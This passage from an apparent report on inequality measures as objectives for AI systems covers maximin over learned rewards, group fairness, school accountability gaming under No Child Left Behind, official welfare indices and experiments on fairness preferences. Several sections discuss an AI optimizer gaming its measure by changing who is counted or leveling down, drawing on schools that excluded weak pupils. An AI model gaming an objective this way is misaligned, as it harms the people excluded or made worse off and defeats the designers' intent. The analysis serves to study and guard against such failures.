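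The system also has to work out which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues measure the gap between the worst-off group and the next by how decided each group's preferences are. In their analysis, the amount of data sufficient to identify the worst-off group grows with the inverse fourth power of this gap, so halving the gap multiplies that amount by 16.

### Rewards without a common scale

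More data can't solve a deeper problem with taking a minimum over learned rewards. The formula for people's choices uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same number to all of a group's rewards leaves every prediction unchanged. It can still change which answer maximin selects:

| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's reward | 3 | 1 |
| Group B's reward | 0 | 1 |
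| Minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Group B's reward plus 5 | 5 | 6 |
| New minimum | 3 | 1 |

Both versions predict that people in group A choose X 88% of the time and that people in group B choose Y 73% of the time, so no amount of comparison data can favor one version over the other. But maximin selects Y under the original rewards and X under the new ones. D'Aspremont and Gevers's results explain why. Applying maximin requires knowing whether Ann is worse off than Bob, and nobody has asked either of them a question relevant to that.

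If the developer doesn't set the constant, it may depend on accidents of training, such as a network's starting weights. One solution is to shift each group's rewards so that the original model's answers average zero. Maximin then protects the group that has gained least from training, which may not be the group that is worst off.

The unit in which rewards are measured is also a problem. A group's rewards lie further apart if its members choose more consistently, whether because they care more or because they choose more carefully. Mukherjee and colleagues state a theorem that the group with the lowest reward under MaxMin is always the one with the least decided preferences. That can't be true of rewards in general, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without making anyone's preferences more or less decided. The theorem could hold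 only if something else has already fixed the zero point of each group's rewards. Where it does hold, an objective meant to help neglected groups gives priority to the people who seem to care least which answer they get.

### Guarantees for every group

Comparisons can fail to reveal even average welfare. Brodkey and colleagues adapt a proof of this by Paul Gölz and others. Suppose 17% of users value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 83% value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. X gives an average welfare of 0.17, about twice as much as any other answer. But with a certain amount of noise in people's choices, X wins exactly half of its comparisons, because the few who care a lot cancel out the many who care a little. Comparisons between the other answers are also even, so nothing in the data indicates that X is best.

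Brodkey and colleagues respond by measuring each group against its own best outcome instead of against other groups. Their method learns from one comparison per user and can give different groups different answers. With enough data, every group on a list drawn up in advance gets at least a certain fraction of the welfare it would have from the best fixed mix of answers for that group. The guarantee holds for all the groups at once, even if they overlap. The fraction is:

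2(e^β − 1) / (β(e^β + 1))

Here β measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. The fraction is 92% at β = 1 and 48% at β = 4. It approaches zero as choices become perfectly consistent, because someone who always chooses the better answer never shows how much better it is. No method can guarantee a higher fraction in the worst case.

The theorem assumes that everyone's welfare from an answer lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so the common scale comes from an assumption rather than from the data. Small groups still need more data overall, because the error depends on the number of comparisons from the group itself.

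The method did well on real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. For the worst-served of six groups, the best fixed mix of coffees was on average 1.08 times as good as what the method served, 1.12 times as good as coffee picked at random, and 1.28 times as good as the mix chosen by Nash learning from human feedback, a standard method that serves everyone the same mix. Training on the whole population's preferences therefore left the worst-served group worse off than picking at random. Serving people differently avoids the conflict between groups, but it isn't possible when everyone must share one outcome, such as where a city builds its only hospital.

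### Who draws the groups

These methods protect only the groups that someone has listed. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of four categories and approves loans like this:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A bank can approve loans at equal rates across races and across sexes while approving no Black women and no white men. In 2018 Michael Kearns and others named this *fairness gerrymandering* and proposed checking many overlapping groups. A developer can also improve a minimax score, which measures the error rate of the worst-off group, by merging groups. Merging a group that has a 30% error rate with an equally large group that has a 10% error rate produces one group with a 20% error rate, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

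Comparing groups also misses inequality within them. Speicher and colleagues used inequality indices that split into between-group and within-group parts to show that training methods that remove the between-group part can raise the within-group part. Total inequality can then be higher than under ordinary training.

Listing more groups helps, but it leaves fewer people in each. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain hardly anyone. Even with Tomar's much coarser combinations of race and sex, two ordinary training runs that differed only in their random seed (which also changed the data sample) had different worst-served combinations 58% of the time.

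Often nobody knows who belongs to which group. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore estimate from the comparisons alone how many people could favor each answer, and choose answers roughly in proportion. They also show that under standard RLHF and Nash learning, a group can sometimes make its favorite answer certain to be chosen by misreporting its preferences. Their method caps how probable a group can make its favorite answer this way, and the cap depends on the group's share of the population.

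Groups also change when people leave. If a service's least satisfied users quit, its average satisfaction rises, just as measured poverty falls when poor people die. The service also loses training data from those users. If a group makes up 20% of users and half of it quits, its share falls to 11%. In the math task above, MaxMin's score for the minority was 0.296 when the minority's share was 20% and 0.194 when it was 10%. The service may then get worse for the group's remaining members, leading more of them to quit. In 2018 Tatsunori Hashimoto and others modeled this cycle and showed that ordinary training can make an initially fair model unfair. Their remedy gives weight only to users whose error is above a threshold, so it needs no list of groups, but the users with large errors will include some whose records are wrong.

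## Public programs steered by distributive targets

Some American schools have deliberately kept weak pupils out of the tests that determined the schools' ratings, whereas unhappy users of a service usually leave by choice. School records track the same children for years, so economists can study in detail how people respond when their institution's future depends on a distributive measure.

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required states to rate schools by the share of pupils who were proficient in reading and math. Schools had to meet a minimum share, which applied separately to several groups, including pupils with disabilities, and was due to reach 100% by 2014. A group below the minimum could still pass if its share of non-proficient pupils fell by 10% in a year. Congress replaced the law in 2015.

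The model for the law was Texas, which in the 1990s rated schools on test pass rates, dropout rates and attendance. A school had to meet each standard for all its pupils together and for its Black, Hispanic, white and poor pupils separately, and one failure usually lowered the whole rating. This is close to maximin across groups, except that the rating depended only on whether each group met the standard, not on how far above or below it the group was. The state ignored any group with fewer than 30 pupils in a subject.

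### Pupils who stopped counting

Suppose a school has 100 pupils, 14 of them in special education. Of the other 86, 69 pass, a rate of 80%. If only 4 of the 14 pass, counting all 14 lowers the school's rate to 73%. Exempting the 10 who would fail raises it to 81% without any pupil learning more.

Choi, in *Included To Be Excluded*, follows Texas schools through three versions of the rule on these pupils.

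| Period | Rule for special-education pupils | How schools responded |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1999 | Their scores do not count | Some place low scorers in special education |
| 1999–2000 | Their scores count if they take the test | Exemptions rise sharply |
| From 2001 | Most exemptions end, but a new alternative test does not count | Low scorers take the alternative test |

Choi measures the effect of the 1999 change by comparing schools that had many special-education pupils with schools that had few, since the former had more to lose. For every additional 10 percentage points of pupils in special education, test participation among those pupils fell by 7 to 10 points. Schools removed the lowest scorers first, so average scores among the remaining test takers rose even though individual pupils' scores did not improve. The exclusions followed the incentives of school districts more closely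 than those of individual schools, which suggests that district leaders made some of the decisions.

This harmed the pupils later. At high schools, the same 10-point difference was associated with a graduation rate 0.7 points lower and an employment rate at ages 25 to 29 that was 1.2 points lower. The losses were mainly among low scorers, whom disability groups had hoped to help by pressing the state to count everyone.

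*Accountability Texas-style* (2012) reports that elementary schools excluded low achievers through language exemptions and missing scores as well as special education. In high schools, more pupils repeated ninth grade or disappeared from the records before the tenth-grade test. The state test showed gains that did not appear on the Stanford Achievement Test, which had no consequences for schools. Anyone who uses a measure as a target would benefit from keeping a second one that nobody is rewarded for raising.

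Florida's experience is similar, though the size of the effect is less certain. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) followed pupils in six large counties from 1991 to 1999, using more than four million yearly records. After the state introduced a new test in 1996–97 and left pupils in most disability categories out of schools' results, a pupil's probability of being in one of those categories rose by 5.6 percentage points. This is an increase of more than 50%, since 8.9% of the sample was in such a category.

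That estimate does not account for an upward trend that began before the test. With separate trends for poorer and richer pupils, the increase is 0.9 points for richer pupils and 3.9 points larger for those eligible for free school lunches. The increase for poorer pupils still looks high, because the recorded rate among free-lunch pupils rose only from 10.6% in the last year before the test to 13.2% three years later. In the two counties where Figlio and Getzler also had earlier test scores, the additional increase for poorer pupils was 1.6 points.

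The timing is stronger evidence than any of these estimates. Fourth grade was the first year in which scores had consequences for schools. Among free-lunch pupils not yet classified as disabled, the share whom schools moved into an exempt category rose from 3.3% to 3.8% between third and fourth grade. It did not change significantly between any other pair of elementary grades, or between any grades among richer pupils.

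No Child Left Behind counted pupils with disabilities as a group of their own, so schools could no longer keep weak pupils out of their results by classifying them as disabled. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would then have a reason to classify fairly strong pupils, such as those with mild dyslexia, as disabled to raise that group's pass rate. A developer who chooses the groups used to assess a classifier can make its results look better in the same way. Florida also discouraged reclassification by offering vouchers to all special-education pupils in its public schools, so a school that moved a pupil into the category risked losing the pupil and the funding.

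### Suspensions and school lunches

A school can also change who takes a test by suspending pupils during test week. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) describes a study by David Figlio of 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools. Each incident led to the suspension of two pupils, so Figlio could compare their punishments for the same event. Lower-achieving pupils were suspended for an average of 2.35 days and higher-achieving ones for 1.91. Schools punished low achievers more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially around the tests, and only in grades where scores had consequences.

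Another researcher on school accountability, Jay Greene, told Education Week that the study was valid but the effects were relatively minimal. A state spokeswoman said the incentive had gone because Florida had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance since 2002. Whether it has gone depends on how the state measures improvement. If the state tracks each pupil's own progress, a low scorer can add as much as anyone, but a school still benefits from keeping low scorers at home if the state compares this year's school average with last year's.

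Some schools instead changed how children performed on the day of the test. Figlio and Getzler cite a study of Virginia schools under threat of sanctions, which during testing periods served meals with more of the nutrients that improve short-term mental performance. There is little wrong with feeding children better, but any resulting rise in scores is not evidence of better teaching.

### Pupils near the pass mark

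A pass rate gives schools a reason to neglect some of the pupils who do take the test. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and four pupils would score 20, 55, 65 and 90. If extra teaching can add 5 points to one pupil's score, only the pupil at 55 can raise the pass rate. The pupil at 20 could fall to 0 without changing the pass rate. The measure violates Pigou–Dalton, because taking 5 points from the pupil at 20 and giving them to the pupil at 55 would count as an improvement.

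In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) found that after Chicago's schools came under test-based accountability, the least academically advantaged pupils did not score higher in math or reading. The evidence of gains among the most advantaged was mixed. These results covered fifth graders and, after an earlier reform in 1996, sixth graders. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of pass mark determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

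No Child Left Behind planned to raise the required pass rate to 100%, which would in principle make every pupil's result count. But a school would then fail if its weakest pupil failed, so a school that could not get that pupil to pass would gain nothing by helping its other failing pupils. It would also have more reason to exclude the weakest pupil.

Pressure on schools sometimes helped. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that Texas pupils whose schools risked falling below the minimum standard were later more likely to graduate from a four-year college and earned more at 25. Schools that were already doing well and wanted a higher rating seem to have responded mainly by exempting low scorers, who later completed college less often and earned less. The same system of measurement had opposite effects, perhaps because exempting a few pupils was enough to win a higher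 rating but not to keep a struggling school above the minimum.

### How far schools resemble an optimizer

Schools are weak optimizers because they can try only a few things. In Texas, parents also sat on the committees that granted exemptions, and the state agency watched the figures and changed the rules. Schools still adapted almost at once. An AI system that can search millions of actions should find gaps in the rules more easily, including ones that no official has thought to monitor.

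Schools are an imperfect comparison for an AI system because they had motives of their own. A good rating could bring money and freedom from some regulations, and a bad one could lead to closure. People with that much at stake will manipulate almost any measure, so the studies can't separate the faults of the measure from the interests of the people being measured. An AI system maximizing the measure needs no other motive to manipulate it. It also lacks the restraint that many schools had from staff who cared about children whether or not their scores counted.

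The measures also differed from the four candidates. A pass mark leads to neglect of the pupil at 20, whereas maximin and Atkinson's equivalent would both give that pupil the most weight. The studies do not show leveling down, which is expected because a minimum standard for each group does not reward making a stronger group worse. The evidence applies best to changes in who is counted, since most of the candidates also reward removing the lowest scorer.

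### An Atkinson index in official use

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) publishes a measure based on the Atkinson index, one of the four candidates. Its Human Development Index is the geometric mean of life expectancy, schooling and income per person, each scaled from 0 to 1. The inequality-adjusted version first multiplies each part by 1 − A, where A is that part's Atkinson index at ε = 1. In the worked example in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), this adjustment lowers Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437.

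At ε = 1, a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and many adults have never been to school. UNDP therefore adds one year to everyone's schooling before calculating A. The result depends heavily on the amount added. For four people with 0, 4, 8 and 12 years of schooling, A is 0.30 with one year added, 0.40 with half a year and 0.59 with a tenth of a year.

Income data have also needed adjustment. Earlier editions of the notes replaced zero and negative incomes with the lowest value in the bottom half percent of positive incomes, and truncated the top half percent. Under such a rule, a change in the income of someone below the floor affects the index only if it lifts them above the floor. The 2025 notes give no rule for zero or extreme individual incomes. They take the distribution from a UN University database and put limits only on the national average, where income above $75,000 per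 person adds nothing to the index.

The formula has a more surprising property. If μ is mean income in dollars and g is the geometric mean, the income part is:

(g/μ) × ln(μ/100) / ln(750)

Multiplying g/μ by average income, μ, would give the geometric mean, g, which rises whenever anyone gains. But UNDP multiplies g/μ by a logarithm of μ, which grows too slowly to offset the division by μ. Suppose four people have $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $10,000, and both the average and the inequality are calculated from these incomes. The income part of the score is 0.388. Destroying $2,000 of the richest person's income raises it to 0.404, and cutting that person's income to about $3,450 raises it to its maximum of 0.431. At Nepal's average income of $4,726, an extra dollar for anyone with more than about $6,400 would lower the score.

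An official index based on a respectable welfare function can still reward leveling down. When average income is above the $75,000 ceiling, as it was in nine countries in 2023, the income part is 1 − A, where A is an inequality index. Maximizing it then means minimizing A, even by lowering incomes, until the average falls to the ceiling. This does little harm in an annual report, since no government can collect a reward for destroying income. It would matter if someone copied the formula into an AI system's objective because a UN agency uses it.

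### The prosperity gap and official income weights

The World Bank's prosperity gap avoids this problem. It is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a standard of $25 a day, which the Bank changed to $28 in 2025 when it updated its price data:

PG = (1/n) Σᵢ 28/xᵢ

For people with $10, $20, $30 and $100 a day, the factors are 2.8, 1.4, 0.93 and 0.28, and the gap is their average, 1.35. The gap also equals $28 divided by the harmonic mean of the incomes. That mean is Atkinson's equivalent at ε = 2, so lowering the gap is the same as raising the equivalent. A gain to anyone lowers the gap, even if that person already has more than $28.

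A person with almost nothing could dominate the average, so the Bank counts any income below roughly a quarter of a dollar a day as that amount. One person at this floor adds about 100 to the sum being averaged. In a population of 1,000 where everyone else has $28, that person raises the gap from 1 to about 1.1. As with other averages of this kind, the gap also falls if that person dies.

Governments use a similar idea when they compare the costs and benefits of a project. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, sets ε at 1.3 and weights each pound by (median income/income)^1.3. A pound for someone on half the median income counts as about £2.46, and a pound for someone on twice the median counts as about £0.41. In the US, a November 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on regulatory analysis, allowed agencies to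 use weights with ε = 1.4. A January 2025 executive order directed the budget office to revoke that revision and restore the 2003 version, which calls for a description of who gains and loses but provides no income weights.

These weights are designed for projects that change incomes only slightly, and they fail if a system applies them to large changes. The four people with 10, 20, 30 and 100 have a median of 25 and British weights of 3.29, 1.34, 0.79 and 0.16. If transfers are free and the weights stay fixed, dividing the 160 units equally adds 123 to the weighted total. Giving all 160 to the person who started with 10 adds 427, the highest possible score, and leaves the other three with nothing. Recalculating the weights after each small transfer would lead the system to give each person 40.

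## What people choose when asked to divide

A weight like the British Treasury's commits a government to a view about how much one person's gain should count relative to another's. Researchers have tested whether the public shares such views, first with questionnaires and games played for small sums of money, and more recently by letting people choose a rule for an AI system.

### Do people accept the axioms?

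In the questionnaire that Amiel and Cowell (1992) describe in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, students did not all accept the Pigou–Dalton principle. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, summarize the pair's later work with 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel. The students had to say which of two economic programs would make an imaginary country better off. One choice was between these incomes:

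(1, 4, 7, 10, 13) or (1, 5, 6, 10, 13)

Moving one unit from the middle person to the second poorest turns the first list into the second, so the principle ranks the second higher. Only 47% of students agreed with the principle on numerical questions, and 33% agreed when it was put in words. Almost everyone approved of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest. The transfer to the second poorest probably got less support because it widens the gap between that person and the poorest from 3 to 4. It doesn't change the poorest person's income, so anyone who objects to it because of the wider gap also rejects separability, and with it the derivation of Atkinson's formula and the prioritarian sum.

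Only 54% of respondents agreed that society is better off when one person's income rises and nobody's falls. Most objections concerned gains to people who were already well off. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that respondents expected the poor to feel worse as others pulled ahead. If so, the objections needn't be support for leveling down, because somebody's welfare falls and the Pareto principle applied to welfare doesn't favor the change. When Steven Beckman and others had groups of five vote on real payments, participants who didn't know their own position rejected gains that left nobody with less in only 10% of comparisons. Chinese participants who knew their position rejected them in 28%.

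Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,028 people in France. In 38% of cases, respondents agreed that a Pigou–Dalton transfer reduced inequality. Agreement rose to 62% for Chateauneuf and Moyes's stricter kind of transfer, which takes the same amount from each of the top ranks and gives the same amount to each of the bottom ranks. Rank weights fitted about 70% of participants better than an Atkinson-style sum did, and the median participant's weights were almost exactly the Gini's. But the Gini welfare function described most individuals poorly, so a designer who chose it because it matches the median would be adopting a ranking that few respondents held.

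People also don't seem to want inequality to be as low as possible. Stefan Traub and others asked students in Hannover to rank twelve lists of five incomes, with some students acting as planners who had no stake in the result. The planners' favorite was (35, 35, 35, 45, 90), in thousands, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.20. A system minimizing either index would have chosen 30 for everyone, which the planners ranked seventh. They ranked the list with the highest mean, (0, 30, 40, 125, 125), tenth.

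The favorite also had the highest minimum, tied with the runner-up. In *Distributional preferences in larger groups* (Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli, 2020), participants chose online between societies of seven or more people. They also favored a higher income for the poorest person, but showed little regard for low incomes just above that. This is closer to maximin than to the Gini, whose weights fall gradually with rank.

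### Choosing a rule behind a veil of ignorance

To see whether people behind a veil choose maximin, as Rawls expected, or the highest average, as Harsanyi expected, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, ran experiments with groups of five students in North America and Poland. Each group discussed four rules and tried to agree on one:

- maximize the lowest income;
- maximize the average income;
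- maximize the average, provided nobody falls below a floor;
- maximize the average, provided the gap between richest and poorest stays within a limit.

In all, 78% of groups chose the floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer report how 356 participants ranked the rules before the discussion, and only five of these participants were in a group that chose maximin. Students in the two places differed in their attitudes and motives, but these differences didn't predict which rule a group chose.

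The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. The 61 floors they chose ranged from $2,000 to $24,000, though more than half were between $10,000 and $14,000. Participants wanted to cover basic needs but worried that a high floor would discourage work.

Under strong optimization, the height of the floor matters a great deal. Take the four people with 10, 20, 30 and 100, and suppose again that 90% of every transfer leaks away. Raising the poorest person to a floor of 12 takes 20 from the other three and leaves a total of 142. A floor of 15 takes 50 from them and leaves 115. If the floor is set above 19.2, no available action achieves it, and the rule doesn't rank the actions that fall short. The rule also gives someone just above the floor no more weight than the richest person.

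Maximin has more support in other experiments. In a large German sample, half of participants chose an equal division, 40% chose maximin and 10% chose the largest total. In an experiment with 167 students in Mannheim, however, only 14% behaved as maximin requires. Maximin's popularity probably depends on which alternatives are offered, and few studies include a floor as an option.

Schokkaert and Tarroux report that people asked to be impartial answer differently when they imagine being an outside observer than when they imagine having an equal chance of each position. In one study, students followed the Pigou–Dalton principle more often as observers. A designer who wants to use people's impartial judgments therefore has to decide which kind of impartiality to rely on.

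People can also change which division they prefer after chance has acted, just as the ranking of options under an ex ante objective can change. James Andreoni and others asked students in San Diego to help divide 20 lottery tickets for a $10 prize between two poor Kenyan households. A computer allocated ten tickets at random and the student allocated the rest. If the computer had given one household six, most students gave that household four, which equalized the chances. Some students then learned that the winning ticket was among the ten they had allocated, and could revise their allocation. They tended to switch to five each, which equalized the remaining chances.

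### Estimates of inequality aversion

Researchers can estimate ε by asking how much leakage people would accept in a transfer, or by asking them to choose between a more equal distribution and one with a higher average. In *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007) asked the same people both questions in a survey mailed to a random sample of 3,000 Finns, 45% of whom replied.

The first question was whether to take €100 from people with more than €3,300 a month to benefit people with less than €800. In one version the poorer group would receive €25 of it, so anyone with an ε above 1 should have approved. About 29% approved, 37% opposed it, and the rest couldn't say. Opponents outnumbered supporters even when €50 would reach the poorer group, which implies a median ε below 0.5. But support fell only from 30% when €50 would reach them to 24% when €1.50 would. Many respondents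 seem to have judged the idea of the transfer with little regard for how much would be lost.

The second question compared possible wages. In one version, low, middle and high earners would get €1,570, €2,340 and €3,480 a month under the first option, and €1,540, €2,580 and €4,340 under the second. The second option would pay low earners only €30 less and middle earners €240 more, but 58% preferred the first and 19% the second. Someone with an ε of 3 would be indifferent between the two, so the median ε by this measure is above 3. Of the people who rejected the leaky transfer, 63% preferred the more equal wages.

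The next table adds other estimates that Pirttilä and Uusitalo or Schokkaert and Tarroux report.

| Who answered | What they chose between | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|
| Students in two countries | Leaky transfers | 0.1–0.2 |
| Finnish public | Leaky transfers | Below 0.5 |
| 92 students in Xiamen | Ways of dividing money behind a veil | 1.16 |
| Swedish students | Income distributions | 1–2 |
| Finnish public | Wage distributions | Above 3 |
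| Participants in a health study | Distributions of health between income groups | 29 |

If the giver is ten times as rich as the receiver, someone with an ε of 0.1 accepts a leak of up to 21%, while someone with an ε of 3 accepts up to 99.9%. The lowest estimate may be too low. Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objects that the experiment behind it forced participants to answer as if they liked inequality. The health estimate concerns people who are both poorer and sicker, so it measures something other than aversion to unequal incomes.

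The Finnish results are harder to explain away, because the same people answered both questions. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that respondents favored fair pay but opposed unconditional transfers to people who weren't working. Respondents may also have preferred the option closer to the status quo, since the more equal wages resembled actual Finnish wages and the transfer would have been a change. Either way, a single ε can't represent these people's views, because the formula doesn't account for why incomes differ or what they were before.

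### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied Rawls's thought experiment to AI in five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really bots. The four players' fields varied from sparse to dense. The participant chose whether the assistant should collect as many trees as possible by helping players with dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had, and others chose before finding out.

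The veil of ignorance raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged in four of the studies, by factors of 2.2 to 9.3. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only bar charts of the results, and the veil had no detectable effect. With 235 participants, that study could have missed a modest effect, but part of the effect in the other four may come from the word "disadvantaged" rather than the distributions.

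The researchers also asked people whether they would choose the same principle again from a new position where it would cost them money. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged said yes, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their position. Among people who had chosen the principle of collecting the most trees, the figures were 29% and 33%. But the second choice was hypothetical, and the harvesting bonus was at most £1.50.

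The experiment supports giving priority to the worst off over maximizing the total, but it can't show that people prefer maximin to every other rule, because participants had only two options. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups mostly chose a floor when that was an option. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such compromises.

### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

The planner in the AI Economist maximized a formula that its designers chose. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to find a rule that people would vote for. In their game, one of four players receives 10 coins each round and the other three receive between 2 and 10 each. Players put some coins into a common fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

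Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2. The rich player contributes 5 and the others contribute everything, so the fund grows from 11 to 17.6.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of endowment contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

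Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares reward players who contribute nothing, the libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality, and under the liberal egalitarian rule the rich player gets back less than the 5 coins they contributed.

Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most simulated votes, and tested it on new players. Each group played ten rounds under each of two rules before voting on which to use again.

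| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their endowment. With the most unequal endowments, it won 47.4% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from a tie. The objective included no inequality index, but the rule still achieved a favorable balance between the Gini coefficient and the total.

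The players knew their positions when they voted, so their votes are not impartial judgments. A player's own payout relative to endowment best predicted their vote, and the simulated voters used exactly that measure. The three poorer players could always outvote the rich one, but they had a reason to restrain themselves. When the rule trained on simulated rational players paid out mainly to them, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection. The learned rule would give almost nothing to someone too ill to contribute, but this case never arose in the game because everyone had coins to give. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of majority tyranny and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective.

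### Preferences about the objective itself

Most allocation systems ask people what they want for themselves and leave the objective to the designer. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, point out that people may also care about what the system is maximizing. In their main example, person i values an allocation at:

vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢDᵢ − βᵢAᵢ

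uᵢ is person i's utility from their own share. Dᵢ is how far others are ahead of i, averaged over everyone else and counting zero for those who aren't ahead. Aᵢ is how far i is ahead of others, averaged in the same way. The system asks for α and β, which measure dislike of being behind and of being ahead, and maximizes the sum of the vᵢ. Shirali and colleagues prove that the relative loss in total utility grows at most in proportion to inequality aversion, however many people there are. One person's loss can be much larger, by a factor that grows with the number of people.

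People asked for these numbers have a reason to misreport them. Suppose a system divides 100 units between Ann, who gets 1 unit of utility from each, and Bob, who gets 2. Moving one unit from Bob to Ann lowers total utility by 1 and narrows the gap by 3, so it raises the objective only if Ann's α plus Bob's β is above 1/3. If both numbers are truly 0.1, Bob gets all 100 units. If Ann reports an α of 0.4, the system equalizes their utilities, and she gets 66.7 units. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to get honest answers.

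Even if people report honestly, the designer still has to decide what should count. In a survey by Matthew Weinzierl, about half of American respondents did not accept envy as a reason to compensate someone, but α gives envy weight. If the designer applies a prioritarian formula to the vᵢ, inequality lowers the score twice, through people's own dislike of it and through the formula.

### What a majority choice can justify

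Manski (2025) argues in *What is the general Welfare?* that economists should base social welfare functions on the variety of preferences people actually have, instead of assuming that everyone is self-centered and alike. An AI system's objective built this way would depend less on its designer's opinions. But Manski notes that some people may want more inequality in a direction they favor, or discrimination against particular groups, and a system that learned from everyone would learn those preferences too.

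Schokkaert and Tarroux say that majority support doesn't make a view of justice ethically acceptable, but they think surveys can inform ethical reasoning because the intuitions of well-paid professors may be biased. A survey can also show that a formula leaves out something most people consider essential. For example, almost all respondents think that effort should be rewarded and bad luck compensated, but all four candidate measures use only how much each person has.

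Majority choices are weakest as evidence about the outcomes a strong optimizer might find. Participants compared a few options researchers had selected, usually for groups of seven or fewer people. In none of the experiments above could participants improve a score by removing the poorest person, nor did researchers ask them whether tiny gains to a million people could justify ruining one.

Fitting a formula to people's answers extends them to cases the survey didn't cover. The Finnish survey used ordinary monthly incomes and didn't ask anyone about taking a person's entire income. Yet the estimates of ε drawn from it fall on both sides of 1, so they imply opposite answers on whether any gain to the rich could make up for leaving someone with nothing.

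## Alternatives to maximizing one measure

Surveys don't settle whether ε should be above or below 1, so a designer may prefer an approach that depends less on ε. The table compares seven approaches.

| Design | Prevents leveling down | Prevents neglect of the worst off | Prevents changes to the population | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare function with strong Pareto | Yes | Depends on the function | No | Simulations and trained models |
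| Minimum rates and welfare floors | Yes | Up to the floor | No | Calculations on real data |
| Acting only where measures agree | Yes | Partly | No | Simulated planning |
| Mixture of measures | If it includes no index | Depends on the weights | No | Very simple simulations |
| Learned welfare function | If all candidates satisfy Pareto | Depends on the judgments | No | Tests of the learning method |
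| Limited optimization | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it | Small numerical example |
| Fixed population | No | No | Yes, except for births | None; an argument only |

The smallest change is to replace an index with a welfare function that satisfies strong Pareto, so that destroying someone's income always lowers the score. Chen and Hooker recommend welfare functions over rules that equalize rates between groups, partly because the designer no longer has to decide which groups to protect. They say that maximizing welfare "tends to promote equity" across all groups, but it does not guarantee it. Maximizing the Gini welfare function, which satisfies strong Pareto, left the person who was hard to help with nothing.

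### Minimum rates and welfare floors

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum-rate constraints*, which require every group's rate to reach a stated level instead of requiring the rates to be equal. They call this "levelling up", because a system gains nothing by lowering a group's rate. In their worked case, an ordinary classifier trained on a dataset of adults' incomes makes positive decisions about men much more often than about women. They compare three corrections:

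- Standard demographic parity raises the women's rate and lowers the men's until they meet. Only this correction makes the classifier less accurate for men.
- Full leveling up raises the women's rate to the men's original rate and leaves the men's alone.
- Partial leveling up raises the women's rate only as far as standard parity did, and again leaves the men's alone. A gap remains, but the classifier keeps more of its accuracy than under full leveling up.

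These results come from the training data, which Mittelstadt and colleagues used because new data would add noise. The case therefore illustrates how the constraint works but is weaker evidence of how well it would hold up in use. The case also depends on being able to make more positive decisions. In cancer screening, someone has to pay to follow up the additional false alarms. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this cost and leave the choice of minimum to local debate.

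A floor can also apply to each person's welfare, which resembles the rule that most groups chose in the veil-of-ignorance experiments. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe person n's preferences by a list of numbers θₙ, one for each feature of an answer. A second list, ψ, summarizes how a model behaves. The person's welfare is θₙ·ψ, the sum of the products, and it is 0 for a model that chooses between answers at random. The designer then solves:

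maximize Σₙ wₙ(θₙ·ψ), subject to θₙ·ψ ≥ bₙ for everyone

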